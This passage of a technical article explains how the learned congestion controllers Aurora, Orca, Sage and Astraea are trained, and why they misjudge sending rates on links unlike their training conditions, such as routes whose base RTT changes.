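# Learned network congestion control and its failures under unseen traffic conditions

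## Congestion control and the training of a sender

Congestion control is the rule by which a computer sets how much data it sends into a shared network. When the senders on a link together exceed its capacity, packets wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the network discards packets. When the senders hold back too far, capacity goes unused. For about three decades, engineers designed these rules themselves, producing what are called hand-written controllers. Since the 2010s, researchers have also used machine learning to train learned controllers. Many of these perform well on links that resemble those in training but poorly on others, without any visible error.

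### What a sender can measure

A flow, one stream of data from a sender to a receiver, travels as packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. Nearly all the sender's information about the network comes from these acknowledgements. From them it can compute how fast data gets through, how long each packet and its acknowledgement took, and which packets went missing. It cannot directly compute the capacity of the bottleneck, which is the slowest link on the path, or the size of the bottleneck's buffer, the memory that holds waiting packets. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), who introduced the learned controller Aurora in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, add that a sender typically has no explicit information about how many competitors it has, when they come and go, or which rules they follow.

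The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. *When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) splits it into transmission, propagation, processing and queueing time. Queueing time is the part that grows with congestion, and the RTT of a path with no queue is its base RTT. Most hand-written controllers regulate a congestion window, which is the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in the network. The sender transmits one window of data per round trip, so its sending rate is roughly the window divided by the RTT.

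A 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 40 ms can carry 4 million bits in one base RTT, which is 500 kB, or about 333 packets of 1,500 bytes. This product of capacity and base RTT is the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fills the path without a queue. A window of 167 packets uses half the link, and a window of 333 uses all of it. A larger window does not increase throughput. The excess data waits in the buffer, and every extra 100 kB adds 8 ms to the RTT.

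The surplus that the link tolerates depends on the buffer. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran pairs of flows over a 100 Mbps link with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the BDP. At a base RTT of 40 ms, these buffers hold 100 kB, 500 kB and 2 MB.

| Buffer | Size | Delay added when full | RTT when full | Window at which loss begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
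| 0.2 × BDP | 100 kB | 8 ms | 48 ms | 400 packets |
| 1 × BDP | 500 kB | 40 ms | 80 ms | 667 packets |
| 4 × BDP | 2 MB | 160 ms | 200 ms | 1,667 packets |

With the smallest buffer, a sender loses packets as soon as its window is a fifth too large, and delay hardly rises before then. A brief burst can overflow a shallow buffer even while the link is mostly idle, as Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026) point out in *BBR Congestion Control*, the draft specification of the hand-written controller BBR. With the largest buffer in the table, the window can reach five times the useful size before any packet is lost, and by then every flow on the link, including any voice call, has an RTT of 200 ms.

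### Cubic and BBR

Cubic takes packet loss as its main sign of congestion. Xu, Ha and colleagues describe it as the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple systems in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the standard that defines it. On a loss, Cubic stores the current window as W_max and cuts the window to 0.7 of that value. The window then follows the curve W(t) = 0.4(t − K)³ + W_max, where t is the time in seconds since regrowth began and K is the time needed to return to W_max. It grows quickly at first, slowly near W_max, and then quickly again to use capacity that may have become free. On the example link with the smallest buffer, a loss at 400 packets cuts the window to 280. The link runs partly idle for a little over a second, until the window reaches 333 packets, and the window takes about 6.7 seconds in total to return to 400. With the largest buffer, the window falls from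 1,667 packets to 1,167, so 100 ms of queueing delay remains even at the lowest point. Cubic does worst where packets are lost for reasons other than congestion, as they are on radio links. Cardwell and colleagues report that with an RTT of 100 ms and a loss rate of 1%, Cubic can sustain at most 3 Mbps, whatever the link's capacity.

BBR builds an explicit model of the path. Version 3, which Cardwell and colleagues specify in their March 2026 draft, estimates capacity as the highest delivery rate measured during the current and previous probing cycles. In each cycle, it briefly sends faster than this estimate because it could not otherwise discover additional capacity. It estimates the base RTT as the lowest RTT of the last ten seconds. BBR multiplies the two estimates to get a BDP, spaces its packets to send at about the estimated capacity, and in most phases caps the data in the network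 at about twice the estimated BDP. Because it tolerates a loss rate of up to 2% per round trip while it probes, scattered random losses harm it far less than they harm Cubic.

BBR must renew its RTT estimate regularly because the sender can't distinguish a queue that never empties from a longer path. If five seconds pass without a lower RTT sample, BBR reduces its data in the network to half the estimated BDP for at least 200 ms and at least one round trip. This lets the queue drain, so the sender gets a cleaner measurement. Throughput falls only slightly, since 0.2 seconds at half rate and 4.8 seconds at full rate average 98% of capacity. The five-second interval is still provisional, and slides from the IETF (2025), the body that publishes Internet standards, list a return to the ten seconds of BBR's first version as an open issue. The estimate can become badly outdated between renewals.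 If a satellite handover lengthened the example path from 40 to 160 ms, BBR would allow only about 1 MB in the network until the old minimum expired, although the path would need 2 MB.

Both controllers therefore rely on assumptions about networks and perform poorly when those assumptions fail. An engineer can read the assumptions in the specification and work out beforehand where they will break, as in the arithmetic above. In a learned controller, the corresponding assumptions are instead in the weights of a neural network. Mazilu and colleagues warn that one can observe patterns in such a controller's behaviour and offer plausible explanations for them, but cannot read the reasons directly from the controller.

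### Reinforcement learning applied to a sender

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a mapping from states to actions, by trying actions and scoring the results. Jay and colleagues apply it to congestion control by dividing time into short intervals. At the start of each interval, the sender uses its state, a record of recent delay and loss measurements, to choose an action, a change to its sending rate. At the end of the interval, it receives a reward, a number that rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. In Aurora and most of its successors, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward.

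Suppose the sender on the example link moves from 90 to 100 Mbps. The higher throughput raises the reward, and training makes that action more likely in similar states. A further step to 110 Mbps brings no more throughput. The extra 10 Mbps goes into the buffer, which fills in 0.4 seconds if its size is 1 × BDP, and losses follow. Because the penalty arrives after the action that caused it, training cannot score each action only by its immediate reward. It maximises a discounted sum, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count. Jay and colleagues found that training quickly produced a good policy with γ at 0.99, but no useful policy with γ at 0, where only the immediate reward counts.

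Researchers train senders in the hope that recent measurements contain patterns too intricate for a hand-written rule. Random loss is the clearest example. Its rate stays the same whatever the sender does, while loss from congestion rises with the sending rate, so a history of rates and losses can separate the two. On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, Cubic left much of the link unused, while a policy trained by Jay and colleagues kept it nearly full. The comparison covers only one 25-second trace of a single flow, but that is enough to show that the pattern can be learned.

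Training usually happens in a simulator, where trials take few resources and a bad action harms nobody. The weights then stay fixed. The policy still adjusts its sending rate as new measurements arrive, but the same measurements always lead to the same action (or, in some designs, the same probabilities over actions), even if that action has just worked badly. Mazilu and colleagues, for instance, tested Orca and two later learned controllers with the weights that their developers had published.

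Those weights reflect the training range, meaning the capacities, delays, buffers, loss rates and competing flows used to train the policy. Aurora's simulator ran a single flow on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with latencies of 50 to 500 ms, and each link's properties stayed fixed during a run. The example link of 100 Mbps and 40 ms is outside that range in both capacity and latency, though it is ordinary for a present-day connection.

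### Simulated, emulated and live networks

A simulator computes what packets would do without running real network software. Researchers can repeat a simulated experiment exactly and vary it freely, but Mazilu and colleagues judge that even the best packet-level simulators lose a good deal of realism. Emulation runs real network software over a link whose capacity, delay and loss the experimenter sets. Mazilu and colleagues used Mininet, which runs many virtual hosts and routers on one Linux machine. Emulation has its own sources of distortion, such as an overloaded processor or hardware features that merge packets. Because two identical runs can also produce different results, they ran every experiment five times.

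Differences between simulation and emulation matter when a policy trains in one and runs in the other. Jay and colleagues found that real packet processing in their emulated network added about 1 ms of latency noise that was absent from their training simulator. This noise is trivial on a path with 100 ms of latency but as large as the latency itself on a 1 ms path.

Live tests, which send traffic across the actual Internet, are the most realistic but the hardest to interpret, because the experimenter controls neither the route nor the other traffic. Mazilu and colleagues object that in the live tests of Orca it is unclear whether the flow met any congestion, and a flow that meets none provides little evidence about congestion control. Nearly all the evidence on how learned controllers fail comes from simulation and emulation. It shows quite precisely what a controller does under given conditions,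 but gives much less information about how often those conditions occur.

### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers have no frozen policy, because they do their learning on the live link. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, describe one that tries out sending rates, scores the results and moves towards the better score. The score for one interval is

u = xᵗ − b·x·(dRTT/dT) − c·x·L

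where x is the sending rate, L is the share of packets lost and dRTT/dT is the speed at which the RTT is rising. The constants t (between 0 and 1), b and c weigh throughput against delay and loss. Vivace doubles its rate every interval until the score first drops. From then on it compares rates slightly above and slightly below the current one, estimates the slope of the score between them, and moves uphill, by a larger step where the slope is steeper. This is gradient ascent, carried out on the network itself.

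On the example link, a trial at 105 Mbps lengthens the queue and raises the RTT by 50 ms every second, while a trial at 95 Mbps adds no queue. If b is large enough, the lower rate scores better, and the sender slows down without having estimated the link's capacity. Dong and colleagues use the rise in the RTT rather than the RTT itself because a sender that has overfilled the buffer and then slows slightly, but stays above capacity, will measure a higher RTT than before. A score based on the RTT itself would penalize that correction.

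Within their mathematical model, Dong and colleagues prove that Vivace does no worse in the long run than the best single fixed rate chosen with hindsight, and the proof assumes nothing about the range of links. But Vivace has to find a good rate by trial, so this long-run guarantee is of little use if the link changes faster than Vivace can search. Sprout, a controller built around a model of mobile networks, outperformed Vivace in a simulated one. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) tries to combine the two kinds of learning. A configurable Vivace runs at the network's edge, where it has to be robust even under adversarial conditions, and statistical learning about the regularities of particular networks happens separately in the cloud.

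A frozen policy conducts no such search, and its sending rate still depends on the regularities of its training links, wherever it runs. In another of their examples, Jay and colleagues ran a trained policy on a link that switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds, and it followed the capacity closely. They attribute this to the policy having learned to treat an absence of loss above 20 Mbps as a sign that 40 Mbps was available. That inference is correct on this link, but on one that rises only to 25 Mbps it would lead to 15 Mbps of excess traffic.

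This difficulty predates the use of reinforcement learning in congestion control. Remy searches offline for the best controller for a range of networks that its user specifies, and Dong and colleagues call the resulting rules inherently prone to degraded performance outside that range. A neural network trained on varied links might do better if what it learns holds for networks in general, but it might also be overfitted to the simulator. The question about Aurora, Orca and their successors is therefore how a frozen policy performs on a link unlike any in its training.

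## How Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea set the sending rate

The learned controllers Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea differ in what they measure, how much one action can change the rate or window, what reward they were trained to maximize, and which links their training data came from. These choices largely determine how much of the training carries over to an unfamiliar link.

### Aurora

Aurora (2019) holds its rate constant through each interval, called a monitor interval, and computes three numbers from the acknowledgements:

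- the latency gradient, which is the speed at which latency is changing, in seconds per second;
- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval in the connection so far;
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

None of the three measures depends on the units or the scale of the link. Jay and colleagues left out quantities such as latency in milliseconds because they vary with the link. Suppose a sender exceeds the capacity of its link by 10%. The excess is 0.5 Mbps on a 5 Mbps link and 10 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, but on either link each second of sending adds 0.1 seconds of queuing delay, so the latency gradient is 0.1. A policy that learned to back off at that gradient on the slow link will also back off on the fast one. However, the latency ratio still depends on the path's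 base latency. A 20 ms queue raises the ratio to 1.5 on a path with a base latency of 40 ms, but only to 1.1 on a path with a base latency of 200 ms.

One interval cannot show a trend, so the policy receives measurements from several recent intervals. Jay and colleagues tried histories of one to ten intervals. Two intervals eventually worked about as well as ten, but one did not produce a comparable policy within the training they allowed. The neural network has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons. With ten intervals of history, it has 30 inputs and about 1,500 weights. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, did noticeably worse.

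The network's output is a number a, which changes the sending rate x as follows:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ · (1 + αaₜ) if aₜ ≥ 0

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ / (1 − αaₜ) if aₜ < 0

The constant α, set to 0.025, damps oscillations. An action of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and a following action of −1 returns it exactly to its previous value. Because each change is proportional to the current rate, the same action works on both slow and fast links, but large changes take many steps. Climbing from 6 Mbps, the fastest link in Aurora's training, to 100 Mbps takes ln(100/6) / ln(1.025), or about 114 intervals, if every action equals 1. If each interval lasted one round trip of 40 ms, the climb would take about 4.6 seconds.

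Training never required such a climb, because the simulator started each sender at a rate between 30% and 150% of the link's capacity. Even from 30%, an action of 1 in every interval fills the link after 49 intervals. A real sender starts without information about the capacity, so it cannot set its starting rate within that range.

The reward for each interval is

r = 10 · throughput − 1000 · latency − 2000 · loss

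with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent. Jay and colleagues chose the constants to balance throughput and latency on the training links. A 6 Mbps link carries 500 packets per second, so filling it earns 5,000 points. A queue of 100 ms costs 100 points, as much as leaving 2% of the link unused. Deep queues cost far more. The largest buffer in training held 2,981 packets, which take six seconds to drain at this speed, and six seconds of latency cancel more than the entire reward for throughput.

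On faster links, the reward gives delay less weight relative to throughput. At 100 Mbps, or 8,333 packets per second, a 100 ms queue lowers the reward only as much as leaving 0.12% of the capacity unused. This does not directly affect the published Aurora, because the policy does not compute the reward when it runs. But retraining it on fast links with the same reward would train it to tolerate much more delay.

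Aurora's reward counts its own throughput but not the throughput of competing flows. Jay and colleagues doubted that training Aurora against a competitor would be enough to make it share a link well. A policy trained against TCP, the protocol family that includes Cubic, might learn to cause occasional packet losses so that its competitor backs off and frees capacity.

### Orca

Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao introduced in 2020, combines learning with Cubic, a hand-written controller that makes most of the decisions. *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, 2023), which introduced Sage, explains that this combination was meant to reduce the problems of controllers that rely on learning alone. Those controllers had high computing overhead, trouble converging and poor performance under unseen conditions.

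Cubic adjusts the window on each acknowledgement, and at regular intervals a policy rescales the result. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, a later system built on top of Orca, give the rule as

W = 2²ᵃ · W_Cubic

where a lies between −1 and 1. An action of 0 leaves Cubic's window alone, and the extremes divide it by four or multiply it by four. On the example link of 100 Mbps and 40 ms, a Cubic window of 333 packets exactly fills the path. An action of 0.5 doubles it to about 667 packets, enough to fill a buffer of 1 × BDP. An action of 1 raises it to about 1,330, and an action of −1 cuts it to 83 and leaves three quarters of the link idle. Aurora would need about 56 intervals at full strength to quadruple its rate.

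Orca's policy acts every 20 ms by default, according to *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Astraea. On the example link, about 167 packets arrive in that time, so Cubic can make well over a hundred small adjustments between one action and the next.

The policy uses six measurements: average throughput, average loss rate, average queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed RTT. They do not include Cubic's chosen window, although the policy could roughly infer it from throughput and RTT. Liao and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a policy without information about how the controller beneath it behaves will have difficulty on networks where that controller behaves differently.

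Orca's reward is based on throughput divided by delay, a quantity that networking researchers call power:

R = [(thr − ζ · loss) / delay′] / [thr_max / d_min]

Here thr_max is the highest throughput observed, d_min is the lowest delay observed, and ζ sets the penalty for loss. delay′ equals d_min when the measured delay is at most β times d_min, where β is a constant above 1, and equals the measured delay otherwise. Liao and colleagues adopted the same idea and explain that ignoring a small queue lets a flow reach full throughput on a link that varies.

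Suppose the delay is the RTT, thr_max is 100 Mbps and d_min is 40 ms. The reward is 1 when the link is full, with no loss and no queue. It is 0.5 if throughput is halved with no queue, or if throughput is full but the RTT is 80 ms and β is below 2. The reward is also 1 for a fully used 6 Mbps link, so the balance between throughput and delay does not shift with capacity, whereas it does in Aurora's reward.

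This scaling works only while d_min and thr_max are accurate for the current link. If a route change raises the base RTT from 40 to 160 ms, a sender that fills the link without building a queue gets a reward of only 0.25, because d_min is still 40 ms. It would get the same reward with a 120 ms queue on the old path. A fall in capacity from 100 to 25 Mbps also limits the reward to 0.25 until thr_max is updated. An outdated d_min still matters after training, when the sender no longer computes a reward. In the traces that Yang and colleagues plot, the policy's delay input is the lowest RTT divided by the current RTT. Mazilu and colleagues warn that such outdated estimates can mislead the policy.

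Orca also relies mainly on Cubic for fairness. If two flows with windows of 80 and 20 packets both lose packets, Cubic cuts them to 56 and 14, and the gap shrinks from 60 packets to 42. Repeated losses bring the windows closer together. Liao and colleagues object that Orca's policy can suppress the reaction to loss and so undo this effect. Under Orca's window rule, an action of about 0.26 multiplies the window by 1.43, which is enough to cancel Cubic's cut. The reward penalizes loss and delay but has no term for how much bandwidth other flows receive.

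Orca's training method stores and reuses past experience, so many machines can collect data at the same time. Aurora's method learns only from data gathered with the current policy. According to Yen and colleagues, training Orca effectively requires a large cluster of specially modified servers. Yang and colleagues point out that even a large set of training traces is finite, so some combinations of measurements never occur in it.

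### Sage

Sage (2023) trains a neural network only on recordings of other controllers, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning, so it sends no packets during training. To make the recordings, Yen and colleagues ran 13 hand-written controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic and the second version of BBR, over more than 1,000 emulated network environments. They collected over 60 million data points, each with the measurements, the action taken and the reward. They chose offline training partly because the usual trial-and-error methods had serious difficulties during long training over many different networks. Offline training could also run on ordinary computing clusters, without modified servers.

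The 13 controllers follow very different rules, so Yen and colleagues record every action in a common format, as the new window divided by the previous one. A cut by Cubic appears as 0.7, and adding one packet to a window of 333 appears as 1.003. The researchers expected the network to learn patterns of increase and decrease from these ratios, whereas exact window sizes might have led it to memorize values that suit particular links.

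Sage has 69 inputs, while Aurora has three per interval. Sage's inputs describe RTT, throughput, loss and unacknowledged data, mostly as averages, minima and maxima over short, medium and long periods. The long periods helped when Sage shared a link with other flows, and the shorter ones helped when it was alone or the link varied. Sage's neural network also has an internal memory, so its response depends on earlier measurements as well as current ones. Unlike Aurora's inputs, Sage's include the actual values of the smoothed RTT and the delivery rate. These give the policy more information about the link, but on a 500 Mbps link the delivery rate can reach values that appear in none of the recordings.

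Two rewards score the recordings. Where a flow has the link to itself, the reward is

R₁ = (r − ξ · l)^κ / d

where r is the delivery rate, l the loss rate and d the delay. The constants ξ and κ set the weight of loss and throughput. Where the flow shares the link with Cubic, the reward is

R₂ = exp(−8(x − 1)²)

where x is the flow's throughput divided by its fair share. If a Sage flow and a Cubic flow share 100 Mbps, the fair share is 50 Mbps and earns 1. Either 25 or 75 Mbps earns about 0.14, so taking too much costs the same as taking too little. Computing R₂ requires knowledge of the fair share, which is available in an emulator but not to a sender on the Internet.

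The policy learns by imitating the recorded controllers selectively. A second network, called the critic, estimates the future reward of each recorded action and compares it with the average for actions the current policy would choose. Training then weights each recorded action by the exponential of the difference, so an action one point better than the policy's average gets a weight of about 2.7 and an action one point worse gets about 0.37. The policy therefore moves towards the better recorded actions and mostly avoids actions that no controller took, for which the critic's estimates would be unreliable.

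Yen and colleagues tested whether this selection matters by training four other policies only to copy recorded actions. In one of their rankings of single-flow runs, every controller within 10% of the best score is a winner. The four copying policies each won between 1% and 8% of the comparisons, and Sage won 38%. This is good evidence for learning from rewards as well as actions, but it doesn't show how Sage performs on unfamiliar links, because the ranking used the same environments as the training.

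The recordings also limit the kinds of change Sage can learn from. In some, the capacity changes during the run, but always to a quarter, half, twice or four times its initial value. Mazilu and colleagues note that the base RTT never changes during a run. Any competing traffic is a single Cubic flow that started earlier.

### Astraea

Astraea (2024) addresses competition between several learned senders. Liao and colleagues argue that rewards based on a single flow's performance are poorly suited to achieving fair and stable sharing. Their example is Vivace, the controller that learns on the live link. At an RTT of 120 ms, three Vivace flows had hardly reached a fair division by the time they ended. Larger steps solved that problem but made the flows unstable at an RTT of 12 ms.

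Each run of Astraea's training therefore places two to five flows on one emulated link. The flows have different RTTs and start at random times, but they all use the same policy and receive the same reward, which depends on the performance of the whole link.

Astraea, like Sage, uses one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate future rewards. Astraea's critic receives information that no real sender has, including the link's true capacity, base delay and buffer size, and the number of active flows. The network that chooses actions receives only measurements of its own flow, so after training each sender runs it without the critic or any information about other flows.

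Each flow computes eight quantities per interval (30 ms during training), and the policy receives those from the last five intervals. Two of the quantities are the highest throughput and the lowest latency in the flow's history, in absolute terms. Liao and colleagues include them because a path with a long RTT responds more slowly and needs more cautious changes. The other six are ratios, such as the current window divided by the product of highest throughput and lowest latency. On the example link, this ratio is 1 when the window is 333 packets and 2 when it is 667.

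Five of the six ratios depend on the highest throughput or lowest latency observed so far, so Astraea, like Orca, has difficulty when these extremes are outdated. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this problem to the rewards of both controllers. In the formulas that Liao and colleagues give for Astraea, however, the reward uses the true capacity and base delay, and only the policy's inputs use the recorded extremes. Those inputs can still be outdated on a live connection, even though the reward was accurate during training.

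Astraea uses Aurora's formula, also with α at 0.025, but changes the congestion window instead of the sending rate. Since an action lies between −1 and 1, doubling the window takes at least 28 intervals of 30 ms, or about 0.84 seconds. Astraea bypasses the kernel's own congestion control, so Cubic makes no adjustments in the meantime.

The reward combines five terms:

R = 0.1 · R_thr − 0.02 · R_lat − 1 · R_loss − 0.02 · R_fair − 0.01 · R_stab

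R_thr is the total throughput of all flows divided by the capacity. R_lat is zero while the average latency stays close to the base delay, and otherwise grows with the excess latency and the sending rate. R_loss measures loss relative to throughput. R_fair is the standard deviation of the flows' average throughputs, divided by their total throughput. R_stab measures how much each flow's throughput has varied over the last five intervals.

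The throughput term depends only on the flows' total throughput, so a flow gains no throughput reward by taking capacity from another. Even a small fairness penalty can therefore favour equal shares. If one of two flows takes the entire link, R_fair is 0.5 and reduces the reward by only 0.01, as much as leaving 10% of the link unused.

Liao and colleagues considered Jain's index, a common measure of fairness that equals 1 when all flows have the same throughput, but rejected it because it changes very little near equality. For flows of 60 and 40 Mbps, it falls by only 0.038. They report a corresponding change of 0.19 in R_fair, although their printed formula gives 0.10. Both values are well above the change in Jain's index, so R_fair provides a clearer signal for training.

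After training, a flow has no information about its competitors' throughput, but all flows on the bottleneck share the same queue. Liao and colleagues plotted the trained policy's actions and found that the delay at which it holds the window steady depends on the flow's own throughput. Flows with unequal shares therefore respond differently to the same queue, which, according to Liao and colleagues, moves capacity from faster flows to slower ones until the shares are equal. They infer that fairness should hold for any number of flows if the relation between throughput and steady delay keeps the same direction at all bandwidths found on the Internet. Their plot covers only flows of 10 to 160 Mbps at a base RTT of 40 ms, so the inference is plausible near those values, but the plot doesn't test it elsewhere.

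### Training ranges

Aurora, Sage and Astraea were trained on different ranges of network conditions, so a link inside one controller's range may be outside another's. The example link is outside Aurora's range but inside the capacity and delay ranges of Sage and Astraea. Only Sage's range includes a 20 Mbps link with an RTT of 30 ms, and only Aurora's includes a 5 Mbps link with a latency of 60 ms. Astraea's training range included a buffer of 0.2 × BDP, but Sage's did not. A gigabit link is outside all three ranges, and none of the three controllers was trained on connections whose base RTT changed while they were running.

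The values below for Aurora come from Jay and colleagues, those for Sage from Yen and colleagues, and those for Astraea from Liao and colleagues, except the entry on changes during Astraea's runs, which comes from Mazilu and colleagues. Orca's ranges are unverified.

| Controller | Capacity | Delay | Buffer | Random loss | Changes during a run | Flows on the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.2–6 Mbps | 50–500 ms latency | 2–2,981 packets | 0–5% | None | One Aurora flow |
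| Orca | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| Sage | 12–192 Mbps | 10–160 ms base RTT | 0.5–16 × BDP alone, 1–16 × BDP with Cubic | No range given | Capacity × 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4 in some single-flow runs | One recorded flow, alone or with one Cubic flow |
| Astraea | 40–160 Mbps | 10–140 ms base RTT | 0.1–16 × BDP | No range given | None in capacity or base RTT | Two to five Astraea flows |

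## How a trained policy goes wrong on an unfamiliar link

A link can be unfamiliar to a policy because one of its values is outside the training range, because its values change in a way that never occurred in training, or because the competing flows or network layout are new. An unfamiliar link can lead the policy to choose a wrong sending rate through several mechanisms. Researchers have observed the wrong rates directly, but they have inferred most of the mechanisms from a controller's behaviour.

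### Three kinds of unseen condition

In the simplest case, a property of the link falls outside the training range, such as a 200 ms base RTT for Astraea, which trained on base RTTs of up to 140 ms. This does harm only if it changes the policy's inputs. For example, a capacity above the training range can change Sage's inputs, which include the delivery rate, but leave Aurora's unaffected.

A pattern of change can be new even when every value is familiar. A fall from 100 to 70 Mbps, for example, starts and ends inside Sage's training range, but its recordings contain only changes by a factor of 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. Yang and colleagues trained their own copy of Orca on links with capacities of 6 to 192 Mbps and base RTTs of 4 to 400 ms, but each link's capacity stayed stable. Any change of capacity during a connection is therefore new to that copy.

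The remaining kind of unfamiliar condition involves competing flows and network layout. Astraea was trained only alongside other Astraea flows, so even a single Cubic flow is unfamiliar. Mazilu and colleagues also tested a layout that none of the learned controllers had encountered, with three bottlenecks in a row, a separate flow on each, and a fourth flow crossing all three. A 10 ms queue at each bottleneck adds 30 ms to the fourth flow's RTT. Its sender cannot distinguish this from a single 30 ms queue, although each link is only a third as congested.

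A single test can be unfamiliar in several ways. In another experiment, Mazilu and colleagues ran a single flow and every ten seconds gave its link a new capacity between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 ms. If the values are uniformly distributed, about 69% of the settings fall within Sage's training ranges for capacity and RTT, but only about 40% fall within Astraea's. Almost none of the changes between settings match a step in Sage's recordings, and Astraea's training contained no changes at all. Poor results alone therefore can't show whether the values or the changes caused them.

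### An outdated minimum RTT

Many policies estimate queueing delay by comparing the current RTT with the lowest RTT measured so far. Suppose the lowest RTT is 20 ms and the network moves the flow to a route with a base RTT of 100 ms. The ratio minRTT/RTT is now 20/100, or 0.2, even if the new route has no queue. On the old route, the same ratio would have meant 80 ms of queueing delay. A policy that learned to slow down at 0.2 will therefore slow down on the new route even when there is no queue to drain.

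Slowing down would have drained the queue on the old route and brought the ratio back towards 1. But the RTT on the new route cannot fall below 100 ms, so the ratio stays at 0.2 or less however little the sender transmits. The flow also needs a larger window than before. At 100 Mbps, 167 packets filled the old path but the new one needs 833, so a sender that kept its old window would use a fifth of the capacity.

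With the old minimum, a window of 833 packets gives Astraea a window ratio of 5, which in training would have meant that the window was five times too large. Aurora's latency ratio is also 5 in this example. If Aurora cut its rate as much as it could in every interval, the rate would halve in 28 intervals and fall to a tenth in about 93, or 2.8 and 9.3 seconds with 100 ms intervals.

The error arises only when a path gets longer, because when a path gets shorter, the first lower sample replaces the old minimum. Jay and colleagues kept each route fixed during training and defended this as reasonably realistic, because Internet routes change far less often than a sender changes its rate. But Aurora uses the lowest latency of the whole connection, so if the route gets longer even once, it can distort every later decision in that connection. Such changes are routine on low-orbit satellite networks,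 where Mazilu and colleagues describe RTT fluctuations as characteristic.

BBR has the same weakness, but only until its old minimum round-trip time expires, within ten seconds. Until then, its cap on data in the network would hold the flow in this example to about 40 Mbps.

Mazilu and colleagues observed behaviour that fits this account. In the run they plot, Orca's sending rate collapses at 140 seconds, when the base RTT rises substantially, and Orca does not respond when capacity increases ten seconds later. Astraea treats a higher RTT as congestion at 120 seconds. The researchers attribute both failures to outdated estimates. The timing supports this explanation, but capacity and RTT changed at the same moments, and the researchers did not repeat the run with a corrected minimum RTT to see whether the senders recovered.

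Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, came closer to a direct test by altering the minimum RTT that each controller received on emulated links. They trained a separate program to choose the alterations that would waste the most capacity. Orca's average use of the link fell from 81.4% to 80.5% when the program could change the minimum by up to 5%, and to 73.7% when it could change it by up to 50%. BBR's fell from 81.5% to 76.9% and 66.8% under the same two limits. A wrong minimum therefore reduces Orca's throughput, though in this test it reduced BBR's more.

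This result is weaker evidence about a change of route. Halving the minimum imitates a path whose base RTT has doubled, whereas the move from 20 to 100 ms leaves the minimum at a fifth of its true value. Chen and colleagues also penalised their program whenever the queueing delay fell below its normal level, to exclude cases where a sender gave up throughput for lower delay. A sender that slows down on an empty link also has low queueing delay, so the penalty steered the search away from the failure in the example. The link delay itself never changed, and because the program kept altering the value that BBR received, renewing its estimate did not help BBR.

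A mistaken minimum RTT also can't explain everything that researchers have attributed to it. When Orca joins a link on which Cubic has already filled a buffer of 4 × BDP, it obtains almost no capacity. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca never having observed the true base RTT or the maximum bandwidth. With a base RTT of 100 ms, Cubic's queue keeps the RTT between about 350 and 500 ms. Orca's recorded minimum is then at least 350 ms, so minRTT/RTT stays between 0.7 and 1, whereas the true minimum would give a ratio between 0.2 and 0.29. The mistake makes the queue look shorter than it is, which should make Orca send faster. If they are right, the effect of the unobserved maximum bandwidth must outweigh that of the mistaken minimum, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

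### Actions that training never scored

A policy also returns actions for states that never occurred in training, so those actions were never evaluated against the reward. Even if each of Orca's six measurements could take only ten values, there would be a million possible combinations at one moment and a trillion across two successive moments. Yang and colleagues trained on 256 emulated links at a time.

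This kind of training does not require a policy to act similarly in similar states. Yang and colleagues tested the consequences while developing C3 (called Canopy in later work), which adds formal checks to Orca's training. They ran ordinary Orca on a synthetic link with varying capacity, and it used most of the available capacity. When they added random noise of up to 5% to its delay reading, it left much of the link unused. On a 40 ms path, a 5% error is about 2 ms, the delay caused by 17 queued packets at 100 Mbps. With the noise, Orca kept a small window even when the reading indicated very little delay, although it had used a larger window at a similar reading without noise.

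The comparison shows that a small measurement error can lead to severe underuse of the link, but not that the policy's output changes abruptly between two nearly identical states. The policy also receives throughput, loss and earlier measurements, which differed between the runs once the sending rates diverged. The noise may have caused one very wrong action or a series of slightly wrong ones that added up.

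The 5% test by Chen and colleagues is a useful check because a 5% change in the minimum RTT changes minRTT/RTT by the same proportion. They used synthetic capacity traces from the Canopy work, and their program chose the errors deliberately. Small errors can evidently cause the collapse that Yang and colleagues plotted, but in these tests Orca lost less than one percentage point of utilisation on average. Its 95th-percentile queueing delay rose more clearly, from 12.5 to 19.0 ms.

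Yang and colleagues argue that Orca would not have behaved this way if it had seen the same inputs in training, because a poor reward would have corrected the action. This is a reasonable inference from how reinforcement learning works, but they did not test it by adding only the missing inputs to the training. Chen and colleagues provide some indirect support, since Orca performed better on a difficult capacity trace after they continued its training with such traces included. This shows that exposure to hard conditions helps, but it doesn't identify which inputs had been missing.

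### Low rates that sustain themselves

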